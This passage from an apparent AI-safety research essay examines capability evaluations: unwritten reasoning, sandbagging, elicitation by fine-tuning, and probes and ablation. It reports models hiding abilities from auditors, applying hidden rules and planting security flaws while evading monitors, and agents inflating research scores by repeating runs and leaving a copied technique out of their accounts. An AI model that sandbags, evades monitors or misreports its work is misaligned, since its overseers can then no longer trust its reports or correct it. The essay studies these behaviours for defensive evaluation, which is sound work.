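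The conclusion is weaker than an inability claim. It is only that someone would see the model do the dangerous thing, which the model may well be able to do. In the terms of Goemans and colleagues, this is closer to a control claim. But the argument's first premise is an inability claim about what the model can do without writing its reasoning down, and a developer has to defend that premise against the usual doubts about whether the testers tried hard enough.

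The argument also doesn't help much with a model that fails on purpose, because a model can fail a hard problem without any reasoning, even if solving it might take pages. This is why Astra can be very good at sandbagging without writing its reasoning down, even though OpenAI's next experiment found that it is very bad at difficult mathematics under the same condition.

### Testing the argument

OpenAI gave Astra and Sol ordinary software tasks, each paired with a mathematics problem to solve in secret. The model had to work the numerical answer into its code without alerting a monitor that watched both its reasoning trace and its actions. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve when reasoning openly, so that it could not answer them at once.

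Neither Sol nor Astra managed to solve problems undetected while writing about something else. Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved those problems, but a monitor that could see everything detected this every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

This is good evidence for the second premise, and better than a measurement of depth because it tests what the model does. It is weaker evidence for the third. OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is easy to spot in a software task. Reasoning about how to weaken a security check might look much like reasoning about how to improve one. A monitor that didn't know what to look for would also have done worse, as OpenAI's general-purpose monitor did with sandbagging.

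The first premise depends on how many steps a model can reason through without writing them down. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this in *The Depth Ceiling* with a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model is given all the connections in a jumbled order and the end point of one path, and has to name the first stop on that path. It can do better than guessing only by tracing the path back one link at a time, so the length of the path determines the number of steps.

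A very small transformer, trained only on whether its final answer was right, learned to solve three-step puzzles without writing down the steps. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given worked examples in the prompt. GPT-5.4 is enormously larger than the small transformer but managed only four more steps. When Xu and colleagues let models write down each step, the models learned to solve twenty-step puzzles almost immediately. The researchers' criterion for success was generous, since a model only had to beat chance by a statistically detectable margin.

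These results support the argument less than they seem to, because the ceiling concerns what a model can discover in training more than what it can compute. Models that learned from five-step puzzles could then solve eight-step ones, but models trained only on eight-step puzzles learned nothing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long puzzles. Ordinary training data contains problems of every length, so it may be closer to that mixture than to the data in Xu's experiment.

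Ashuach and colleagues then raised this limit by giving models feedback during training on every intermediate step as well as on the final answer. On the same kind of puzzle, two small versions of Qwen3 managed 18 and 15 steps, up from two and three with ordinary fine-tuning. With longer training and fewer paths to choose between, models reached 31 steps.

The researchers then trained a model to serve a hidden aim while doing an ordinary job. In one experiment, it assessed loan applications and decided them by a hidden rule that took five steps to apply. The model followed the rule on all 252 test cases and gave plausible financial reasons for nearly every decision. A strong monitor flagged 1.6% of its outputs, compared with 1.2% for a model with no hidden aim. In a second experiment, the model planted a security flaw in 99% of the programs it completed. In both experiments, it worked out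 the hidden result before it began to write its reasoning.

The argument still holds in a narrower form. Ashuach and colleagues had to train the model to use the hidden rule, and a model that was only told about the rule, without being trained on it, either revealed what it was doing or did no better than chance. Planning a serious attack also takes far more than five steps. But the experiments show that a limit measured after one kind of training need not hold after another. A developer can know how it trained its own model, but not how others will retrain it if the weights are public.

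Newer models may already have passed the earlier ceiling without special training. In the September analysis, Astra answered every question correctly without written reasoning on a task that required up to ten successive look-ups. GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The task differs from Xu's puzzle, so the step counts are not directly comparable, but a ceiling measured on GPT-5.4 is poor evidence about Astra.

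### Where the argument fails

Most long tasks can be split into shorter ones, but the argument treats a dangerous task as one long chain of thought. An agent that writes a program, for example, can run it, read the error message and decide what to fix. The program and the message hold the intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to write them in its reasoning trace.

Suppose a ten-hour task splits into twenty pieces, and a model with a half-hour horizon has an even chance of completing each piece without writing its reasoning down. If it gets one try at each, its chance of completing all twenty is about one in a million. If it can tell when a piece has failed and gets five independent tries at each, the chance rises to 53%. Real tries would not be fully independent. Astra gave almost the same answers each time in the no-CoT tests, so a retry would help mainly when the failure gave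 the model new information, as error messages often do.

OpenAI saw something similar in its decoy-attack experiment. When the prompt mentioned the monitor, some of Astra's successful attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings, and could be detected only from the actions. Splitting up a task therefore moves the evidence from the trace to the actions, which helps little if each action looks harmless.

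*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a model trying to escape oversight would need only enough unseen reasoning to gain some unmonitored time, when it could work out the rest of its plan. A human attacker can reduce the unseen reasoning needed even further by doing the planning and asking the model a series of short questions.

The half-hour figure also comes from mathematics, and what a model can do without writing its reasoning down varies greatly between kinds of task. The September analysis gives these scores for answers without written reasoning.

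| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Among the sets that allowed a separate estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on detecting sabotage from a record of an agent's actions. The time a person takes on a problem is a poor guide to how many sequential steps it requires. A person may need hours to read a long record that a model can take in all at once, but only a few minutes to solve a number puzzle in which every deduction depends on the one before.

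This matters most in biology, where OpenAI still relies on an inability claim. Many biology questions depend more on knowledge than on long deduction, and Astra gets nearly nine in ten graduate-level science questions right without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level require the model to predict biological outcomes, such as how a change to a protein will affect what it does. A model might do this by recognising patterns, in which case it could succeed or fail without writing down much reasoning.

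Finally, the first premise would no longer hold if developers let models reason at length in their internal activations. A model built this way passes its internal state directly from one step to the next, and Redwood calculates its total depth by multiplying the depth of a single pass by the number of steps. After a thousand steps, the depth of the hypothetical 100-layer model would rise from 9,300 to 9.3 million, and hardly any task would be too long for it to do without writing its reasoning down.

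Nothing suggests that Astra works like this, and METR's June review found that the models it examined could not, given their architectures. Developers have to check again for each new design, but they can calculate depth before training begins, whereas they can measure a time horizon only on a finished model. Redwood wants companies to publish the depth of their models. Pachocki's statement gives only a ratio to GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI has not published.

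## How hard evaluators must try before a failure counts

When evaluators can't read a model's reasoning, they have to change the test or the model to find out why it failed. If the prompt was confusing, a clearer one should raise the score. If the model was refusing, a version trained not to refuse should do better. If nothing they try raises the score, inability becomes a more likely explanation. How much more likely depends on what they tried, because each elicitation method can rule out only some of the other explanations.

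### What each method rules out

Prompting and repeated sampling take the least effort. Repeated sampling makes it less likely that a model fails through bad luck, and rewording the request makes it less likely that it fails because of bad wording. Wording can have surprising effects. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Neither method helps if the model lacks a tool it needs, and neither helps much if the model is holding back.

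Tools and scaffolding let a model browse the web and run code, but they can also cause failures. In Anthropic's latest biology test, teams worked through research scenarios with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2 and submitted reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached Anthropic's second biology threshold. But the teams also ran into significant operational problems. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's explanation that these came from its products and tools and not necessarily from the model. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the software.

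Evaluators can avoid open refusals by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse, but outside testers often don't have one. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the public model Claude Fable 5 hands a broad range of biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so anyone who tests Fable's biology through the public service is partly testing Opus. Even a version trained not to refuse may answer worse than it could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training aimed only at open refusals could teach a model to underperform covertly.

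Fine-tuning on the task is the strongest of these methods, and still the most widely adopted according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). It trains the model to give good answers, so it can override a bad prompt, a refusal and a habit of holding back at once. It can't supply a missing tool, so evaluators also need good scaffolding. It also depends on good training examples and a model that doesn't resist the training.

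### Models with a planted ability

Evaluators know of very few real cases in which a model had an ability that ordinary prompting missed, which makes it hard to find out how well fine-tuning uncovers such abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues created cases artificially by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. Since they could measure the score with the password, they knew how much there was to recover.

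Fine-tuning recovered most of the password-protected ability with very little data. A single demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

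The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own ability, however many demonstrations it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is worse for OpenAI's Critical level in biology, where the threats are new and there may be no expert work to copy.

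Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell good answers from bad, not demonstrations. It often recovered most of the hidden ability, but only if the model already gave good answers sometimes. Models locked to imitate a very weak mathematician rarely produced a solution worth rewarding. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, although fine-tuning on example traces quickly recovered the ability.

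### An audit full of false alarms

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether people who didn't know could work it out. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model.

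| Model | What the red team made | Blue team's estimate before it could train the models | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a much smaller model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger that does so only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest model that sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
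| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. It got four of the five models wrong and described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". The team probably exaggerated its estimates to meet the 90% rule, but that doesn't explain why it trusted the wrong model.

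Reading transcripts and prompting the models caused much of the trouble. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but plenty in those of the honest models. An AI agent helping to read them flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. Prompting raised Cedar's scores less than Yew's, and some prompts unrelated to the task also raised honest models' scores.

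The blue team was 95% sure that Yew, a small model padded to look larger, was sandbagging, even though the team had an unpadded copy of the same model as a trusted reference. It expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it mistook Yew's real weakness for sandbagging.

The probes did better. Those trained to detect deception gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and higher ones when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The blue team, with some reason, didn't trust the probes enough to act on these scores. Double negatives triggered the probes on Baobab and Oak, and Maple looked deceptive only because the team had compared it with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversation. In tic-tac-toe, the probes gave higher deception scores to the games Cedar played well than to the ones it lost on purpose.

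The probes failed completely on Oak. Their scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password. The team discovered the problem when it told Oak to sandbag and the probe's score didn't rise, and it ignored that probe from then on. After the game, the researchers trained new probes on sandbagging. These were about as useful as the old ones and also failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

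In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It trained them repeatedly on a single worked solution from Claude Opus, a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, especially on the tests where it had been hiding the most ability. Training Cedar not to refuse almost eliminated its refusals, but its test scores generally fell.

The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking puzzle. Training on other tasks didn't improve Oak's hacking score, so the team wrongly concluded that Oak was probably honest. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject unlocks others, but in those experiments the model was hiding its ability in both subjects. They also found that examples from a subject where the model wasn't hiding its ability weren't very effective. A developer therefore can't train a model on a convenient harmless task and assume that this will also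 reveal any dangerous abilities it is hiding.

The researchers later found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 for the password. At least some of the difference probably came from new learning, though the demonstration may also have brought out ability that the password didn't. Tic-tac-toe is a clearer case of teaching, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves it had seen. Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it.

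This makes fine-tuning a poor way to detect sandbagging, because a model whose score rises may have been hiding the ability or may just have learned it. The ambiguity doesn't weaken a claim of inability, since a model whose score stays low has failed even with help. A developer may, however, end up treating a model as dangerous because of something the evaluators taught it. That isn't a mistake if attackers can fine-tune the model themselves. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging, without waiting until they can detect it.

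### From effort to a miss rate

"We tried hard" is difficult to weigh as evidence. Planted abilities make it possible to replace the phrase with a miss rate, the share of models whose ability a method fails to bring out. Suppose evaluators fine-tune N models with planted abilities and recover the ability every time. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a perfect record at least 5% of the time is:

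m = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

In the earlier formula, s was the probability that a capable model fails every attempt because of a shared cause. If fine-tuning leaves only a fraction m of those cases, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio rises from 1/s to 1/(s × m). With s still at 0.1, this gives the following figures.

| Planted models, all recovered | Miss rate could be as high as | Ceiling on the likelihood ratio |
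|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 13 |
| 11 | 24% | 42 |
| 29 | 10% | 100 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,000 |

The two sandbaggers in the auditing game belong in the top row, which helps explain why Taylor and colleagues decline to give detection rates. The second row comes from *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), in which Le, Tan and Williams-King recovered nearly all of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models by editing their activations. Fine-tuning did just as well on every model. Even the figure of 42 is generous, because the researchers had locked all eleven in much the same way. It would take about 300 perfect recoveries to match the ceiling of 1,000 that OpenAI's trace monitor allowed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

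Those 300 recoveries would also have to resemble the real case. There is good evidence that a miss rate measured on one kind of hiding can be badly wrong for another. Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes disrupts sandbagging and raises its score. In Taylor's experiments, noise roughly doubled the scores of models prompted to sandbag. On Cedar and Oak, the average gain was about 9%, compared with about 4% for the same models on tasks where they were performing well. Le and colleagues found that noise failed on all eleven of their models. They also found that sandbagging has a different internal pattern depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning produced it.

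Fine-tuning has been more reliable across these settings, but no one has measured it against a frontier model that began to hide an ability on its own. Planted abilities are probably easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small experiment they ran, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model with its own reasons for hiding an ability could also perform well whenever it suspected training and keep underperforming elsewhere. But it might have to reason about when and how to sandbag, and that reasoning could reveal the sandbagging.

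A model that reasons in its activations might not leave even that clue. Planted models are a fair stand-in in this respect, because Cedar and Oak had no need to write about sandbagging. They are less useful for judging how much training it would take to bring out such a model's abilities. If the model works out a short answer internally, a demonstration may have no written steps to show, and evaluators would need something closer to the few hundred examples of the multiple-choice case than to the single example that unlocked Cedar. OpenAI's Critical-level biology tests, which require predictions, could well involve short answers like this.

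### When to stop

Goemans and colleagues ask for separate evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough and that the model was not sandbagging. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. Modest elicitation can be enough for a case about amateurs, but a case about skilled attackers needs the best available, which means searching thoroughly for good prompts, adding tools and scaffolding, and fine-tuning.

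At that level, evaluators should keep refining all of these on a set of practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large improvement. The developer then submits for independent review a record of the process, including transcripts of individual runs. Goemans and colleagues also want evaluators to follow what others achieve with similar models. A developer can support all this by showing that it followed outside guidelines such as METR's and passed audits of its management.

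The template by Goemans and colleagues also lists defeaters, which are possible reasons its argument could fail. Other groups may keep their best techniques secret, and a government may have better training data than the evaluators. Against sandbagging, the template relies mainly on fine-tuning, arguing that a scheming model could not get past it without a sudden jump in ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. OpenAI's tests of Astra have since made that view hard to defend, so the argument now depends more on fine-tuning.

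Evaluators can check for diminishing returns more easily if they record their best score against their total effort. Suppose the pass mark is 60%, and the best score is 20% after ten hours of work, 28% after twenty, 32% after forty and 34% after eighty. Each doubling of effort adds half as much as the one before. If that continues, the score will level off near 36%, well below the pass mark, and the evaluators can reasonably stop using that method.

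Evaluators can't yet conclude that a model is incapable when their results plateau. A plateau shows that more of the same is unlikely to help, but it is little evidence about methods they haven't tried. The blue team spent its first phase on Cedar without learning what a single demonstration later revealed. Evaluators should therefore start a new curve with each stronger method, and give a failure much weight only once the curve for fine-tuning is also flat. Even then, a model that resisted the training would produce a flat curve, and only the miss rate indicates how likely that is.

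Curves can also flatten because the runs are too short. In *InnovatorBench*, a set of AI research tasks, agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance, so a two-hour limit would have understated their ability.

The rule about spurious failures is harder to apply without a readable trace. A broken tool usually shows up in the record of what the model did, but a misread instruction may show up only as a wrong answer. As traces get shorter, evaluators will find fewer spurious failures whether or not fewer occur, which will make the rule easier to satisfy.

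Cheating can also make the curve unreliable, as it did for METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated still left the estimate very uncertain. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives it as 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but that judgement could not have depended on the exact figure.

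### A costly failure

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave two models an unusually generous chance to succeed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for post-training, the later stages of a model's training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

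Neither model came close to matching SDPO. Counted generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower, and some of the gain came from breaking the rules. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models had reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In this case, readable reasoning helped Epoch reject a false success. An inflated score is the safer kind of error for an inability claim, but it would also hide a plateau, because lucky runs would keep raising the best score.

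The failure is good evidence that these models could not do the task as Epoch set it, but weaker evidence that nobody could get them to do it. The models had computing time to run their own experiments, which rules out a shortage of resources. The failure could still be due to a poor prompt or a model that wasn't trying, which fine-tuning might have ruled out. Fable 5's result may also partly reflect its safeguards against use in developing frontier models, since inventing a post-training technique is close to the work they target.

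Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the work never mentioned the technique, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 still fell short of the original score when Epoch gave it the paper.

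If a model already knows the answer, a high score doesn't show that it can invent anything, while a low score becomes more informative because the model has failed at the easier job of carrying out someone else's idea. Astra's result therefore can't show whether it could have thought of SDPO, but together with the others it suggests that these models also have trouble with execution. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a separate pair of case studies, reached a similar conclusion about research whose success is harder to check.

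AI may still contribute substantially to AI research. thezvi cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. thezvi also reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. A developer whose danger threshold concerns the pace of research can't rely on a test of whether a model can do a whole project alone.

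## What probes and ablations can show

If a model resists every attempt to train it, its score stays low whether or not it has the ability. The developer can then look inside the model, since it has the weights and can record the activations. Probes read the activations, while ablation, steering and noise injection change the model internally so that the evaluator can observe the effect on its behaviour. These methods can work without a readable trace, so they matter more as traces get shorter. They usually support narrower claims than the ones evaluators want to make, which are that an ability is absent or that a model isn't holding back.

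### How a probe works

To train a linear probe, researchers collect examples they can label, such as honest and dishonest answers. They run the model on each one and record its activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h. They then look for weights w and an offset b that make

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The weights define a direction among the activations, and the score depends on how far h lies along it. The model itself doesn't change.

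Researchers test a probe on examples they kept out of its training. They usually report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

An evaluator might train a probe to find knowledge that a dangerous task requires. If the probe finds nothing, the model may still have the ability, because the knowledge may be somewhere the probe did not read or in a form it had not learned to recognise. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained several kinds of probe to recognise sabotage by AI agents. On the open-weight model Kimi K3, a set of linear probes that read a single position in the text reached an AUROC of 0.89. Probes that combined information across many layers and positions reached 0.98, so the linear probes had missed information that was there.

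A model may be unable to use knowledge that a probe finds in it. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a small model called Ouro during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right better than the model's confidence in the words it was writing did (AUROC 0.758 versus 0.515). But a language model that read the same words did about as well, and none of Kirin's attempts to use the signal to improve Ouro's answers worked. A positive result from a knowledge probe is therefore a reason to try harder to elicit the ability, but it doesn't refute the claim that the model lacks it.

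Probes for deliberate underperformance may be more useful, because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to know was false. They then tested two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

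Another of their experiments comes closer to sandbagging. They picked multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to push it towards a different answer. On the larger models, their most flexible probe detected almost perfectly when the model had switched from its original answer.

### What a silent probe is worth

Suppose a model has failed its tests, and an evaluator runs a probe that flags 80% of models that are holding back and 10% of honest ones. These are its hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the probe flags nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of an honest failure is:

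(1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate) = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

The strength of a negative probe result as evidence that a model lacks an ability depends mostly on how often the probe misses the ability when it is present. Suppose a probe detects the ability in 80% of models that have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of models that lack it. A negative result is then 4.5 times as likely from a model without the ability as from a model with it. An evaluator who started at even odds would still see an 18% chance that the model has the ability. Eliminating the false alarms would raise the ratio only to 5, whereas raising the hit rate to 99% would raise it to 90.

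Like a monitor for sandbagging, the probe can't detect a capable model that failed because it lacked a tool. The probe's hit rate therefore replaces d, the monitor's catch rate, in the earlier formula, but only for the part of s that comes from sandbagging.

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how much a hit rate can vary within one model. They trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so, when its instructions identified the customer as an enterprise. Otherwise the model behaved normally. They then asked it about the goal in both settings.

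| Case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio if the probe is silent | Doubt left, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 4.5 | 18% |
| Hidden goal, enterprise customer | 94% | 2% | 16 | 6% |
| Same model, free customer | 2% | 2% | 1 | 50% |

Both hit rates were measured on single answers rather than whole models, but they differ sharply. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free customers may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't quite a lie. That doesn't help an evaluator, because the same weights produce the hidden behaviour for other users. For free customers, the probe caught almost nothing at a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 2%, despite a moderate AUROC of 0.75. Evaluators therefore need the hit rate at the threshold they will use.

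The probe did worst on a model trained to sandbag on mathematics, one of eight models with planted goals in the study. Its AUROC on that model was 0.63, rising to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers think the model did not normally represent itself as having the goal. If so, a lie detector that works well on models that scheme could miss one that underperforms out of habit, without any plan. OpenAI's findings about Astra's safety research suggest this kind of underperformance is a realistic concern.

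Evaluators can't measure the hit rate on the suspect model, because they don't know whether it is holding back. They have to measure it on models with planted abilities, and the figure's reliability depends on how closely those models resemble the suspect one. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell a sandbagging model from the original it was based on. The probes also flagged 99% of examples from harmless fine-tuned models, because they had learned to detect fine-tuning. When the researchers used matched harmless models for comparison instead, the probes met the study's standard on only one of five new training runs. Both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate therefore have to come from models similar to the suspect one in size, design and training. For the hit rate, the models also have to hide their abilities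 in a similar way.

Testing a probe also takes many models with the ability planted in them. If a probe detects the ability in eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from 44% to 97%. With a 10% false alarm rate, a negative result could be anywhere from 1.6 to 36 times as likely for a model that lacks the ability as for one that has it. Asking each model hundreds of questions doesn't solve this, because a probe that misses the ability in one model will probably miss it on most of that model's answers.

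### Ablation

A probe can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. To find out, researchers can remove the information and see whether the behaviour changes. In mean ablation, they replace the part of the activations that lies along a direction v with its average:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + mv

Here v has length 1, and m is the average value of the activations along v over a set of ordinary examples. Using the average instead of zero keeps the activations closer to their normal range. The researchers also ablate random directions for comparison, because any disturbance may change some answers.

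An evaluator could ablate a direction that seems to make the model hold back, and then repeat the test. If the model now succeeds, the claim that it lacks the ability is false. If its score stays low, the result shows only that removing that direction wasn't enough to raise it. The model may still be holding back, because the evaluator may have ablated the wrong direction or the model may have a second route to the same behaviour.

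*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) shows how much work it takes to interpret an ablation that doesn't change a model's answers. The paper studied small models that reason in latent tokens, which are activations that a model feeds back to itself in place of words. The models normally used six latent tokens before answering, but on two sets of logic problems, removing all six almost never changed the answer. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning on the same problems.

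The ablation shows that the latent tokens weren't necessary, but the models could still have worked out the answer while reading the question. Earlier work had credited the tokens with carrying out a search. To test that, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer with or without latent tokens, so both modes had the same training. On the logic problems, the two modes' scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The models' advantage apparently came from their training rather than the extra computation, which the ablation alone could not have established.

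### Evidence for one claim used for another

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a good result from one method to support a claim that only another method could test. The paper distinguishes four properties. A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and visible if anyone can see it. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it better than a simple baseline can, and localizable if researchers can locate it in a compact part of the model.

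In the first case study, the open model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Probes on its activations detected whether its reasoning had identified a flaw, followed the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But the researchers recorded the activations while the model reread its own reasoning, and a classifier given only the text did about as well. The probes may have detected only the text the model was reading.

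The ablation was more informative. Removing the direction for "identifies a flaw" changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. Of the 27 answers that had identified a flaw, 13 no longer did. This suggests that the model used the direction, but the evidence is weak. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034, without correction for multiple tests, and only 36 of the 59 pairs of outputs had a readable verdict in both outputs.

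Li and colleagues then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury was right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing "correct". Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Two people who judged the DeepSeek-14B analyses agreed moderately with each other, and much more than the jury agreed with either of them. The jury had all the information it needed, so the problem seems to have been its judgement.

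The second case study used 398 multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, DeepSeek-14B chose that answer 112 times. In 48 of those cases, it had answered correctly without the claim. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a test, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. The test therefore doesn't show that the trace helped.

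The researchers also used activation patching to find where the claim about the professor's opinion affected the model. In seven tests, they copied activations from a run without the claim into a run with it and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer returned. A search over layers and positions found some promising sites, but these didn't hold up in follow-up tests. As with any null ablation, the mechanism may be spread across the model or the methods may have missed it, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out either possibility.

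The first case would be a stronger example if the traces were known to be faithful, but the ablation only suggests that they are. The general argument doesn't depend on this, because a monitor can be too weak to judge even a faithful trace. Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should publish a "licensing statement". It names the property claimed and the material examined, such as activations, a raw trace or a summary. It also lists every link the claim depends on between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and marks each as supported, unsupported or assumed.

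A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link, conditionally licensed if some links are assumed and the rest are supported, and not licensed if any link is neither supported nor assumed. In one example, a university audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. The evidence allows the university to use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in similar cases, but not to show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

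The same format would expose the gaps in a claim that if a probe detects nothing, the model isn't holding back. The claim assumes that holding back would leave a trace in the activations, and that this probe could detect it in this kind of model. Unless the developer has tested both assumptions, the conclusion is conditional at best. But the format doesn't record how strong each link is. The monitor's 22 correct answers out of 22 get the same tick as 22,000 out of 22,000 would, so a developer still needs a likelihood ratio.

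### Steering and noise

Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing one:

h′ = h + αv

The evaluator chooses the direction v, for example one associated with trying hard, and the strength α. If steering makes the model succeed reliably, the ability could be elicited. If it doesn't, the evaluator has learned only that this direction at this strength doesn't help, and the model may still have the ability. Kirin tried several interventions on Ouro, including steering along directions derived from probes, and none improved its answers. Yet *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports consistent gains in accuracy from interventions on other models' latent reasoning, guided by an analysis of its structure. One failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the next would fail.

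Evaluators can use noise injection without knowing where in the model to look. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to a model's weights because they expected the noise sometimes to disrupt sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying ability. They raised the noise in small steps, repeated this with five random patterns, and divided the best score by the score without noise. A ratio well above 1 suggested that the model had been sandbagging.

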